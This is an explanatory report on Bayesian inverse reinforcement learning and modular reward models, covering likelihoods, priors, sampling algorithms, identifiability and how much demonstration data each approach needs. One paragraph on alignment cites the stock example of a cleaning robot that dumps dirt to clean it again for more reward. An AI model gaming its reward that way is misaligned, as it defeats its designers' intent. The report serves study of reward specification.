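# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and modular reward models: how much demonstration data each needs

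## What does it mean to infer a reward from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the goals of an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, from a record of its behaviour. An observer assumes that the agent tries to maximise some quantity, called its reward, and looks for the reward that would make the recorded behaviour sensible. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies the reward and a program learns how to earn it. IRL is called "inverse" because it starts with the behaviour and infers the reward.

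Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two uses in mind: finding out what a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is maximising, and apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill by watching an expert. The best-known early success was in apprenticeship. Researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

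### A walker in a room

An experiment on walking contains all the parts of the problem. In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) analysed recordings of 25 people who wore head-mounted displays and walked across a virtual room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres. The room had a grey path leading to a green disk, with blue spheres as targets and red cubes as obstacles. An object vanished when the walker ran into it. The walkers were given one of four instructions at a time: follow the path only, follow it and avoid the cubes, follow it and collect the spheres, or do all three. They were not paid for spheres, and the value each walker placed on a sphere could not be observed directly, so it had to be inferred from how they walked.

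Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the present choice. Its parts are these:

- A *state* is the information about the surroundings that the agent needs for its decision. For the walker this is where they stand, how the path runs, and where the remaining spheres and cubes are.
- An *action* is something the agent can do next, say a half-metre step in one of eight directions.
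- The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after each action. A step to the left puts the walker half a metre to the left, and a step into a sphere also removes the sphere.
- The *reward function* attaches a number to each state or event: perhaps +1 for a sphere, −1 for a cube and a little for each step on the path.
- The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that fixes how much a reward one step later counts against one now.

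A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or gives each action a probability, in every state. We can compare actions by their *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy.

Suppose a room contains one sphere worth 1 and no other rewards. A step to the left would leave a walker two steps from the sphere, and a step to the right would leave them four steps away. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the step left has a Q-value of 0.9², or 0.81, and the step right has 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If γ is 0.5, these values fall to 0.25 and about 0.06, so the same sphere is worth much less to a walker who discounts steeply. This makes it harder for an observer to infer the reward, because someone who walks past a distant sphere may care little about spheres or may care little about anything that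 far away.

One recorded crossing is a *demonstration*, also called a trajectory. It is a sequence of *decisions*, each made up of the state the walker was in and the action the walker took.

### The inverse problem

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) reports Russell's statement of the problem, in which an observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. The observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. In the vocabulary above, the observer has the states, the actions, the transition function and some demonstrations, but not the reward.

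Demonstrations hardly ever determine a unique reward. Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's introduction *Learning from humans* explains their condition for a finite set of states, which is that the action the agent takes in each state must lead to a future at least as good as any other action would. Each such comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Together, these inequalities rule out some reward functions but leave a whole region of others. A reward of zero everywhere always lies in that region because it makes every policy optimal.

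More plausible rival explanations are harder to rule out. Suppose the path in the recording room runs straight from sphere to sphere. A walker who cares only about the path will take the same steps as one who cares only about the spheres, or one who cares about both in any proportion. An observer could record a thousand crossings of that room and still be unable to tell these walkers apart.

This ambiguity also makes it hard to say when an inference has succeeded. Arora and Doshi review several measures. Comparing the inferred rewards with the true ones can mislead, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers but leaves the best policy the same. Counting the states in which the inferred and true rewards lead to different actions gives every error equal weight, though a single wrong action in the wrong place may ruin the task. They prefer to measure how much true reward an agent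 would lose by acting on the inferred reward. Computing this loss requires knowing the true reward, so the measure suits simulations but not human subjects. Any claim that a method needs only a certain number of demonstrations therefore depends on which measure is used, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### Why not copy the walker?

A program can learn to cross rooms as people do without inferring a reward. One can train it directly on the recorded decisions, so that in each state it takes the action the person took. This is called imitation, and its simplest form is behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning needs no model of the environment and no theory of the person's goal. It may well be enough when new situations closely resemble the recorded ones.

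Imitation can fail when the situation changes. Suppose the floor becomes slippery, and a step sometimes carries the walker half a metre too far. People on a dry floor pass close to the cubes, so a program that copies them will now slide into the cubes. A program that has inferred "cubes are bad" can replan with the new transition function and give them more room. More generally, Arora and Doshi note that even a slight change in transition noise can make a learned policy useless, while the reward stays the same. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

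A reward transfers if it is the right one, but the demonstrations may not show which one is right. Caring about the path and caring about the spheres both fitted the old room perfectly, but they would lead to quite different walks in a new room with the spheres well off the path. The same problem arises when the transitions change. According to Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, earlier work had shown that transfer to new dynamics is possible when the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. The variety of the demonstrations therefore matters as well as their number. Since expert demonstrations are costly, Villin and colleagues propose a method for choosing where to collect them.

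Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, study reward inference because hand-written rewards have a poor record. In a stock example, a designer rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt, and the robot's best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes it as typically very difficult to write a reward that never encourages unwanted behaviour in realistic settings. Inferring the reward from people's behaviour could avoid this problem, and the inferred reward can then guide a system in situations that nobody demonstrated.

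A wrong reward also guides the system in those situations, where it has no demonstration to follow. The reward can be wrong because the observer has a wrong theory of how people choose. People have systematic biases, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) warns that a wrong assumption about them can produce agents that misunderstand what people want. *The Specification Trap* (2025) warns that a reward inferred from behaviour in existing environments may no longer apply once an AI system has changed those environments. Reward inference also addresses only one part of the alignment problem, which is finding out what a system should aim for. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained on a correct reward still fails to behave as intended outside its training conditions.

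### Degrees of belief about rewards

Ng and Russell chose among the many rewards that could explain the observed policy by picking one that separates that policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir thought that a typical set of demonstrations holds too little information to justify a single answer, so they proposed keeping every candidate reward and assigning each a probability. Their method is Bayesian, which means that it uses a fixed rule to revise these probabilities based on evidence.

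The *prior* is the probability the observer assigns to each reward function before seeing any demonstrations. The *likelihood* is the probability that an agent with a given reward function would have made the recorded decisions. The observer multiplies the two for each reward function, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the probability of each reward function after seeing the demonstrations.

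In a small example with invented numbers, an observer considers two reward functions, "path only" and "path and spheres", and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. The walker then leaves the path to fetch a sphere. A person who values spheres would do this with probability 0.8, and a person who values only the path would do it with probability 0.1, since people drift and misjudge. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability gives 0.05 for "path only" and 0.4 for "path and spheres". After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, "path and spheres" has a probability of about 0.89. A second detour of the same kind raises it to about 0.98.

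In the earlier room, where the walker's path runs from sphere to sphere, both reward functions give each recorded step the same probability. The products of those probabilities are therefore equal, and the posterior stays at 0.5 for each reward function however many crossings the observer records. The posterior shows that the ambiguity remains, which is an advantage over a method that returns one reward function without showing that another fits equally well.

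The 0.1 in the example also matters. Ramachandran and Amir allow the expert to make mistakes. In their likelihood, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q-value, so good actions are common and bad ones are rare but possible. A single mistake therefore lowers the probability of the true reward function without ruling it out.

### One number per state, or three weights

Using only two candidate rewards keeps the arithmetic easy, but a real observer has to specify the full set of candidates. There are at least two very different ways to do that for the walker's reward.

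Ramachandran and Amir give every state its own reward value and infer a posterior over whole lists of these values, an approach this report calls *full-reward inference*. It assumes so little about the reward that it can express even a walker's dislike of one corner of the room, but the list of values can be very long. Dividing the virtual room into half-metre squares gives about 255 of them. Because spheres vanish when the walker collects them, the state must also record which are left. Five spheres have 32 possible combinations, which increases the list to 8,160 values, and adding five cubes that vanish in the same way increases it to more than 260,000. A crossing in half-metre steps takes perhaps 20 decisions. Each decision gives information about more than one state, because Q-values include future rewards, but 20 decisions are still very few for so many unknowns.

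Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, started from Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood but divided the crossing into three component tasks, or *modules*: following the path, avoiding obstacles, and approaching targets. Each module has its own small state space, such as the walker's position relative to an obstacle, and a reward whose shape the observer fixes beforehand. The observer then infers only one *module weight* per module, which sets how much that task counts in the walker's choices. This reduces the list of 8,160 values to three weights, only two of which can vary freely because Rothkopf and Ballard require them to sum to one. Zhang and colleagues, who built on this work, also estimate a discount factor for each module, bringing the total to six numbers.

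In Bayesian terms, the three-weight description is a prior that gives probability zero to every reward function that no setting of the weights can produce. A prior that rules out or disfavours most reward functions by assuming parts or some other regularity is called a *structured prior*. Features can provide such structure as well as modules. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng had already written the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features, which also leaves the observer with weights to find instead of a value for every state.

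Rothkopf and Ballard had a practical reason for wanting fewer unknowns. Experiments yield little data from any one person, and pooling data across people would describe an average walker rather than any individual. In the virtual room, each person made four crossings under each of four instructions. The instructions were meant to change what the person valued, so strictly only four crossings bear on any one reward function. The objects also moved between crossings, so a value for a particular square of floor in one layout would be of little use in the next, whereas a weight for "spheres" carries over.

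The assumption built into the weights may be wrong. Rothkopf and Ballard find it reasonable to assume that the reward for reaching a target depends on the target's position and not on where the obstacles are. This may be true of many walkers, but no choice of three weights can describe a walker who enjoys grabbing spheres from between two cubes. The fitting procedure will still return three weights for this walker, and more crossings will make those weights more precise without fixing the mismatch. The question is how many demonstrations an observer saves by describing a person with three weights instead of thousands of values, and how much this raises the risk of describing that person wrongly.

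## How does Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning work?

The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 in the detour example were invented. Ramachandran and Amir derive such numbers from the candidate reward functions. For each candidate, an observer can work out the best policy and the Q-value of every action in every state. Those Q-values determine how probable each recorded decision was under that reward function.

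### From Q-values to probabilities

Ramachandran and Amir make two assumptions about the observed agent, whom they call the expert. The expert tries to maximise total reward, and so is not, for example, trying out actions at random to explore. The expert also follows a fixed policy, so the choice made in a given state does not depend on the time or on what happened earlier. The probability of action a in state s, if the reward function is R, is then

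P(a | s, R) = exp(η Q(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(η Q(s, b; R))

Here Q(s, a; R) is the Q-value of taking action a in state s and then following the best policy for R. The denominator sums over every action b available in that state, so the probabilities add up to one. This rule is called the *Boltzmann likelihood*. The *inverse temperature* η sets how reliably the expert picks the action with the higher Q-value.

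When there are two actions, only the difference between their Q-values matters. In the earlier room with one sphere, the step towards the sphere had a Q-value of 0.81 and the step away had about 0.66. A walker takes the better step about 58% of the time when η is 2, about 96% when η is 20, and 50% when η is 0. Ramachandran and Amir treat η as a fixed parameter, so the observer has to choose it.

The fixed policy also makes a long record easy to handle. Given the reward function, each decision depends only on the current state, so the observer multiplies the probabilities of the individual decisions to get the likelihood of the whole record. The observer then combines this likelihood with the prior, as in the detour example.

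### Three moves to the right

Suppose a walker stands between two exits, one step from each. Walking through an exit ends the crossing and earns that exit's value. The observer sets η to 2 and considers three equally likely reward functions, which assign a value of 1 to the right exit only, the left exit only, or both. The observer records three crossings, each a single decision, and the walker goes right every time.

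If only the right exit has value, moving right has a Q-value of 1 and moving left has a Q-value of 0. The probability of moving right is therefore e² / (e² + e⁰), or 7.39 / 8.39, which is about 0.881. If only the left exit has value, the probability of moving right is 0.119. If both exits have value, the two moves have equal Q-values and the probability is 0.5. Cubing each probability gives the likelihood of three moves to the right.

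| Exit with value 1 | One move right | Three moves right | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right only | 0.881 | 0.683 | 0.84 |
| Left only | 0.119 | 0.0017 | 0.002 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.15 |

The prior is one third in every row, so it cancels. Dividing each likelihood by their sum, 0.810, gives the last column.

After three moves to the right, "left only" is very improbable, but there is still a 15% chance that the walker values both exits equally, because a walker with no preference would go right three times in a row in one case out of eight. Each further move to the right multiplies the odds of "right only" against "both" by 0.881 / 0.5, or about 1.76. The probability of "right only" first exceeds 0.99 after nine moves to the right in total.

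These numbers depend heavily on η. If the observer had set it to 0.5, the same three moves would have given posteriors of about 0.57, 0.13 and 0.30, and it would take about 21 moves to pass 0.99. So the amount of data an observer needs depends partly on how reliable they assume the walker is. Some rewards would stay tied at any value of η. For example, values of 5 and 4 on the two exits predict exactly the same moves as values of 1 and 0.

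The denominator of the likelihood matters too. Ramachandran and Amir write it only as a normalising constant and drop it in their proof about sampling speed. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it out as a sum over actions, as above. An observer who scored each move by exp(ηQ) alone would find "right only" and "both" tied at about 0.5, because a move to the right has a Q-value of 1 under either. The evidence against "both" is that the walker could have gone left for the same reward and never did.

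### Choosing a prior

A prior for a real task has to cover every possible list of rewards, with one value for each state. Ramachandran and Amir mostly treat the values in different states as independent, and they suggest a few shapes for the prior on each value:

- A uniform prior between a lowest and a highest reward suits an observer who knows nothing else.
- A Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero suits tasks in which most states have negligible reward.
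- A Beta prior, which favours values near either end of the range, suits planning tasks in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.

Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the expert's policy is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy.

An observer often knows that similar states tend to have similar rewards, but independent priors leave this out. Ramachandran and Amir used this knowledge in simulated adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure. Each state recorded the agent's position and facts such as whether it had a key and whether a door was locked. Once the agent is picking up the treasure, the lock no longer matters, so states that differ only in whether the door is locked should have related rewards. The researchers expressed this with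 an Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, which ties each state's reward to those of its neighbours. This prior gave inferred rewards significantly closer to the true ones than a uniform or Gaussian prior did. It is mildly structured, because each state still has its own reward but the rewards no longer vary independently.

Choi and Kim's results suggest how much a good prior can help when data are short. They divided grids into regions, gave each region a weight, and supplied 10 demonstrations of 50 decisions each. On a 24-by-24 grid with 144 weights, the distance between their estimate and the true weights was 8.46 with a uniform prior and 1.30 with the Gaussian prior that had generated the weights. The policies improved much less, with the loss in true reward falling from 0.57 to 0.45. Most of what the prior corrected seems to have had little effect on behaviour, which is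 another reason to be wary of comparing rewards directly.

### Why use the posterior mean?

A posterior over thousands of values is too unwieldy to act on, so an observer usually wants a single summary. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the posterior mean, which minimizes the expected squared error when the goal is to estimate the reward.

Their second reason for using the mean reward applies to an apprentice that has to act. For a fixed policy, the expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, with weights that depend on how soon and how often the policy visits it. Averaging this sum over all the candidate reward functions gives the same result as computing it once with the average reward function. The best policy for the mean reward therefore also has the smallest expected loss across the posterior. In the two-exit example, the mean reward is about 0.998 at the right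 exit and 0.156 at the left, so the apprentice should go right.

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean can lead to a policy that contradicts the demonstrations. They construct a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other always returns to the left end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first action is best in every state, and the demonstrations show the expert choosing it in each one. The observer knows the three middle rewards and has to infer only the two at the ends. The policy based on the posterior mean still picks the wrong action at the left end when the prior is centred on the true rewards, and in two states when the prior is uniform. The most probable reward gives the right policy with either prior.

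The two results are compatible. The Boltzmann likelihood allows for mistakes, so the posterior keeps some probability on rewards under which the expert's actions were errors, and the posterior mean includes those rewards in its average. This is sensible if the expert may have made mistakes. In Choi and Kim's example the expert made none, and an observer who knew that could have raised η, which would have moved probability away from those rewards. The example is still a good argument against trusting the mean when there is little data and η is a guess.

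Any single summary also hides how the unknown rewards depend on one another. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) gives an example on a three-by-three grid, where the expert heads for a goal that ends the run. After 50 recorded decisions, the posterior still allowed the goal's reward to be positive or mildly negative, because the expert might like the goal or might be going there to escape unpleasant squares. The samples showed that the goal's reward could be negative only if other squares had negative rewards too, a link that a list of nine average rewards would not show.

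### PolicyWalk

With one unknown per state, computing the mean exactly would require an integral with as many dimensions as there are states. Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by sampling instead. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, belongs to a family called *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. It takes a random walk through the candidate reward functions, arranged so that in the long run it spends time at each one in proportion to its posterior probability. The candidates lie on a grid with spacing δ, and the walk goes as follows:

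1. Start at a random reward function on the grid and compute the best policy for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function, in which the reward of one state is higher or lower by δ.
3. Compute the Q-values that the current policy would have under the proposed reward.
4. Check whether, in any state, some other action now has a higher Q-value than the one the policy picks. If so, update the policy by *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions.
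5. Divide the posterior probability of the proposed reward by that of the current one. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the proposed reward. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio and stay put the rest of the time.
6. Return to step 2, and after many rounds average the reward functions visited.

The two-exit example shows how step 5 works. With a spacing of 1, "right only" and "both" are neighbours because they differ only in the value of the left exit. When the walk is at "right only" and proposes "both", the ratio is 0.15 / 0.84, so it accepts the move about 18% of the time. It always accepts the move back, so it spends over five times as long at "right only" as at "both", which matches the posterior. The walk has to pass through "both" to get from "right only" to "left only", since only one value changes at a time. The posterior's rescaling constant cancels in the ratio,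 so there is no need to compute it.

Most of the computation is in steps 3 and 4. The likelihood depends on Q-values, which depend on everything the agent might do later, so even a small change to the reward of one state can alter the Q-values of many others. Finding the Q-values for a fixed policy requires solving a set of linear equations, one per state. PolicyWalk saves some computation by starting from the old policy, because a small change in reward usually leaves the best policy the same or nearly so. But it still has to recompute the Q-values for every proposal, including those it rejects.

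The number of proposals also grows with the number of states, N. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, it needs to grow only with the square of N, provided that the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They consider this condition harmless because scaling the rewards back up afterwards doesn't change the best policy. But dividing every reward by N has the same effect on the likelihood as dividing η by N, so the guarantee applies to an observer who assumes the expert is less reliable the more states there are. If η rises to compensate, the bound in their proof grows exponentially.

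Bajgar and colleagues measured how long PolicyWalk takes to produce the equivalent of one independent sample, since successive samples in a random walk resemble one another. It took 0.86 seconds on a grid of 9 states, 9 seconds with 36 states and 246 seconds with 144 states. At the last rate, a thousand independent samples would take almost three days. The virtual room has more than 144 states, because it contains 255 half-metre squares and the state also includes which spheres and cubes remain.

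The original tests compared PolicyWalk with Ng and Russell's algorithm on random tasks of 10 to 1,000 states. Ramachandran and Amir used two kinds of imperfect expert, one that had stopped learning slightly short of the best policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. With both kinds of expert, PolicyWalk came substantially closer to the true rewards and led to better policies. On a task with 16 states, they also compared PolicyWalk's samples with the rewards that had produced the same trajectory and found the two sets very similar. The main comparison varied the number of states but not the number of demonstrations, so the results show that the method can be accurate but not how little data it needs.

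### Faster methods and the data they need

Later researchers mostly tried to reduce the amount of planning required. A faster algorithm does not by itself reduce the number of demonstrations needed, because two algorithms that compute the same posterior from the same decisions leave the observer equally uncertain. A method needs less data only if it uses other information or makes better use of the demonstrations than the method it replaces.

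Choi and Kim replace sampling with a search for the single most probable reward function, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They show that Q-values change smoothly with the reward almost everywhere, so a program can start from some reward and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that raises its posterior probability. Each adjustment may still require planning, but the search takes far fewer steps than sampling. The program also stores the policies it has found and reuses one when a new reward falls in the region where that policy is still optimal. This reuse made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

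Using only the most probable reward mainly saves computation. With the same demonstrations, it also led to better policies than the posterior mean in most of Choi and Kim's comparisons. On a simulated racetrack, an expert who liked speed took about 20 steps to reach the goal. A policy based on the most probable reward took about 25, and one based on the posterior mean took about 33. On the grids, Choi and Kim's figures support their claim of consistently better results only for the Gaussian prior. With a uniform prior, their method's weights were farther from the truth than PolicyWalk's in all four comparisons, and its policy was clearly worse in one. The method also discards the probabilities of other rewards, which are the main attraction of the Bayesian approach. In the two-exit example, it would return "right only" and drop the 15% chance that the walker values both.

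*Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* (How and Michini, 2012) describes another way to save computation, which is to concentrate the inference on states similar to those the expert visited. If the expert stayed in one part of a room, changing the reward in a far corner barely affects the Q-values along the recorded path. PolicyWalk will therefore accept almost any value there and spend much of its time sampling these values. How and Michini report substantially faster convergence with solutions of the same quality. Their method does not reduce the data needed. It skips rewards that the demonstrations contain too little information to determine, so the observer still does not know them afterwards.

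In *variational inference*, the observer chooses a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and looks for the member closest to the posterior instead of drawing samples. Chan and van der Schaar's 2021 method, AVRIL, does this and also trains a neural network to estimate the Q-values, so it needs no separate planning. In the control tasks that Bajgar and colleagues describe, AVRIL finished training in one to five minutes.

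AVRIL gains speed by giving up some accuracy. It keeps only one estimate of the Q-values and treats it as certain, so its posterior over rewards can be far too narrow. On the three-by-three grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that this posterior gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and a dangerous square. AVRIL also failed to rate the dangerous square as worse than most others, because the expert had never stepped on it and AVRIL does not use a model of the environment. A method with such a model can take into account that the expert avoided the square even though it lay on a tempting route. A version of AVRIL with a model corrected this second fault.

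Bajgar and colleagues' own method, ValueWalk, returns to sampling but reverses the calculation. Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, while going from Q-values to rewards takes one subtraction per action:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected Q-value of the best action in the next state)

In the room with one sphere and a γ of 0.9, the step towards the sphere has a Q-value of 0.81, and the best action after it has a Q-value of 0.9. The reward for that step is therefore 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, which is correct because the walker has not reached the sphere yet. ValueWalk proposes a set of Q-values, computes the rewards they imply, then checks the rewards against the prior and the Q-values against the demonstrations. The calculation is simple enough that the program can also compute which direction increases the posterior, so it can propose distant candidates that are still plausible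 instead of moving one grid point at a time.

On the small grid, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching posteriors. With 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds per independent sample and PolicyWalk took 246. A version of PolicyWalk with the better proposals but the old direction of calculation took 18 seconds. The better proposals therefore made sampling about 13 times faster, and avoiding the planning made it about another 24 times faster.

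Since the posteriors match, ValueWalk needs exactly as much data as PolicyWalk. It seems to need less than AVRIL. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two using between 1 and 15 demonstrations on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. Both methods came close to the expert's performance with 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk got there with fewer. They suggest this is because ValueWalk tracks uncertainty about Q-values, and AVRIL's predictions on new demonstrations fit that explanation. With few demonstrations of the landing task, AVRIL gave the expert's actions an average probability equivalent to about 0.00005, though there were only four possible actions. ValueWalk's better use of data required a great deal of computing, with training taking between 2 and 19 hours.

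*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates the likelihood directly from data. It assumes that the observer already has demonstrations from other tasks in the same setting and knows the reward function behind each. For example, a hospital might have treatment records in which the doctors wrote down their goals. To judge how probable a decision is under a candidate reward, the method checks how many recorded decisions made under similar rewards resemble it, giving closer matches more weight. This technique, called *kernel density estimation*, replaces the Boltzmann likelihood, so the sampler never has to compute a Q-value.

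This saves both computation and demonstrations of the new task. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, Mandyam and colleagues gave their method demonstrations from four tasks with known rewards. When it had fewer than 1,000 decisions from the new task, the policies based on the rewards it inferred lost less than AVRIL's, or about the same. Giving AVRIL a prior based on the known rewards did not reliably close the gap. But the method depends on demonstrations from other tasks, along with their true rewards, which someone also has to collect. Such records may not exist for a walker whose values nobody can observe.

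Mandyam and colleagues also prove that the posterior settles on rewards that explain the behaviour as both sets of demonstrations grow without limit, provided the known rewards cover the range of possible ones well enough. They do not prove how quickly this happens. On a five-by-five grid with 25 separate rewards to infer, their method directed an agent to the correct corner but got the rewards of some other squares wrong. For larger problems, they described the reward with a few features. On the ten-by-ten grid, the method had to infer only two weights, one for each coordinate, and it recovered the reward almost exactly.

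## How much data does full-reward inference need?

Mandyam and colleagues' proof concerns records that grow without limit, so an observer with 20 recorded crossings can't use it to determine whether 20 is enough. That depends on what the observer counts and what the record is needed for.

### Units and targets

Some researchers count trajectories (here, crossings), and others count decisions, about 20 per crossing. Theorists often count queries to a simulator. In each query, a program picks any state and action, and the simulator returns a next state and, in some versions, the expert's choice. A query can be more informative than a recorded decision because walkers choose their own routes and may never enter the area the observer wants to learn about. A figure of 1,000 could therefore mean 1,000 crossings, about 50 crossings, or simulator queries with no recorded crossings.

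Demonstrations may be needed to estimate reward values accurately, to predict the expert's next action, or to learn a policy that loses little true reward. An estimate can meet the first and third goals but fail the second, as an example from Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, shows. An expert chooses between a muffin worth 1, a cake worth 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup worth −1. Suppose an observer infers 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup. No value is off by more than 0.01, and an apprentice who acts on these values chooses the cake and loses only 0.01. But if the expert always takes the best option, the observer's prediction of cake is always wrong.

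Some preferences take far more data to learn than others. With the Boltzmann likelihood and an η of 2, the expert picks the muffin 50% of the time, the cake 49% and the soup about 1%. An observer soon learns to avoid the soup, because if it were as good as the other two, the probability of 20 choices in a row without it would be about 0.0003. Learning that the muffin is better than the cake takes about 40,000 choices, the number at which the one-percentage-point difference in their frequencies is twice its standard error.

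Comparing two methods' errors on the same demonstrations does not show how many demonstrations each needs to reach a given error. Choi and Kim tested two priors on the same 10 demonstrations and got errors of 8.46 and 1.30. If the error fell with the square root of the amount of data, as sampling error usually does, the worse prior would need about 42 times as many demonstrations, or more than 400, to match the better one. If part of the 8.46 comes from rewards that predict the same behaviour, no number would be enough. To show that one method needs less data, an experimenter has to run both with several amounts of data, as Bajgar and colleagues did with ValueWalk and AVRIL.

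### Sampling error and ambiguity

More data reduces only sampling error. In the two-exit example, a walker with an η of 2 who values only the right exit goes right 88% of the time. An observer who knows η can estimate the difference in value between the exits with a standard error of about 0.15 after 100 crossings and about 0.08 after 400.

Ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the exact probability of every action. One source is the scale of the rewards. The likelihood contains η and the Q-values only as a product, so exits worth 1 and 0 with an η of 2 give the same move probabilities as exits worth 2 and 0 with an η of 1. The observer can settle the scale by assuming a value for η, but a wrong value makes every inferred reward too large or too small by the same factor. This makes comparisons between people unreliable, because a walker whose inferred rewards are twice as large may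 care twice as much or may just be more consistent. A wrong η can also conflict with the prior. If the observer sets η to 1 and allows only exit values from 0 to 1, no candidate can give a move to the right a probability above 73%.

Another source is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for every step from s to a next state s′ as follows:

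new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The Q-value of every action in state s then falls by Φ(s). This leaves the differences between actions unchanged, so the best policy and the Boltzmann probabilities also stay the same.

The resulting rewards can look odd. For example, suppose a walker on a chessboard moves one square up, down, left or right at every step, never stops, and has a discount factor γ of 0.9. A potential of −1 on dark squares and 0 on light ones adds 1 to the reward of every dark square and subtracts 0.9 from the reward of every light one. Because every route alternates between the colours, the changes along any route from a dark square add up to 1 − 0.81 + 0.81 − 0.656 + 0.656 and so on, which comes to 1. The changes therefore don't affect which route is best, and no record of these walks can reveal whether the walker loves dark squares or doesn't care about colour.

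How much freedom is left in general? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer this exactly for an agent that values reward but also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Such an agent follows the same exponential rule as in the Boltzmann likelihood, with Q-values that include the bonus. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, the rewards that produce this behaviour are

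R(s, a) = (1/η) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v in the next state)

where v can assign any number at all to each state. Each choice of v gives one reward function, and v(s) is then the total value the agent expects from state s onwards. For the two exits, with v at zero once the walker has left, the formula gives −0.063 + v for the right exit and −1.063 + v for the left. Setting v to 1.063 gives the values 1 and 0, and setting it to 5.063 gives 5 and 4.

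Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns in a three-by-three grid with four actions. The grid has 36 rewards, one for each action in each state, but the observed action probabilities supply only 27 independent numbers, because the four in each state must add up to one. This leaves nine degrees of freedom in the rewards, one for each state.

Ramachandran and Amir's version has fewer unknowns because it assigns one reward to each state instead of one to each action in each state. On the same grid, there are nine unknowns and 27 observed numbers. Cao and colleagues derive conditions under which such rewards are identifiable. These conditions can fail, as they do on the chessboard, where all the actions available in a square lead to squares of the same colour.

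The ambiguity starts to matter when the setting changes, as with the path and the spheres. On a board that allows diagonal steps, an apprentice whose reward favours dark squares will stay on them forever.

### Seeing the agent in several environments

The observer could have prevented the apprentice's mistake by recording the walker on a board with diagonal steps, where a real liking for dark squares would have shown up as long diagonal runs. Which terms cancel depends on the environment's transition function and the discount factor γ, so terms that cancel in one environment may not cancel in another. Cao and colleagues show that if an agent keeps the same reward, its behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to a constant.

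A new environment can change behaviour without being "sufficiently different". A second chessboard with some squares blocked off would change the walker's routes, but every route would still alternate between dark and light squares. A thousand walks on ten such boards would leave the observer as uncertain about colour as before, while a few walks on a board that allows diagonal moves could resolve the uncertainty.

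### Bounds on the amount of data

Theorists have worked out how fast the data requirement grows in the worst case. Their results use these symbols:

- S is the number of states and A the number of actions.
- H, the *horizon*, is the number of decisions in one run.
- ε is the largest error the observer will accept, with rewards usually limited to between −1 and 1.
- δ is the accepted probability of missing that target.

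Researchers in this area usually try to find the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal. This avoids having to choose between rewards that fit equally well.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the hardest environments any method needs a number of simulator queries proportional to at least

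H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

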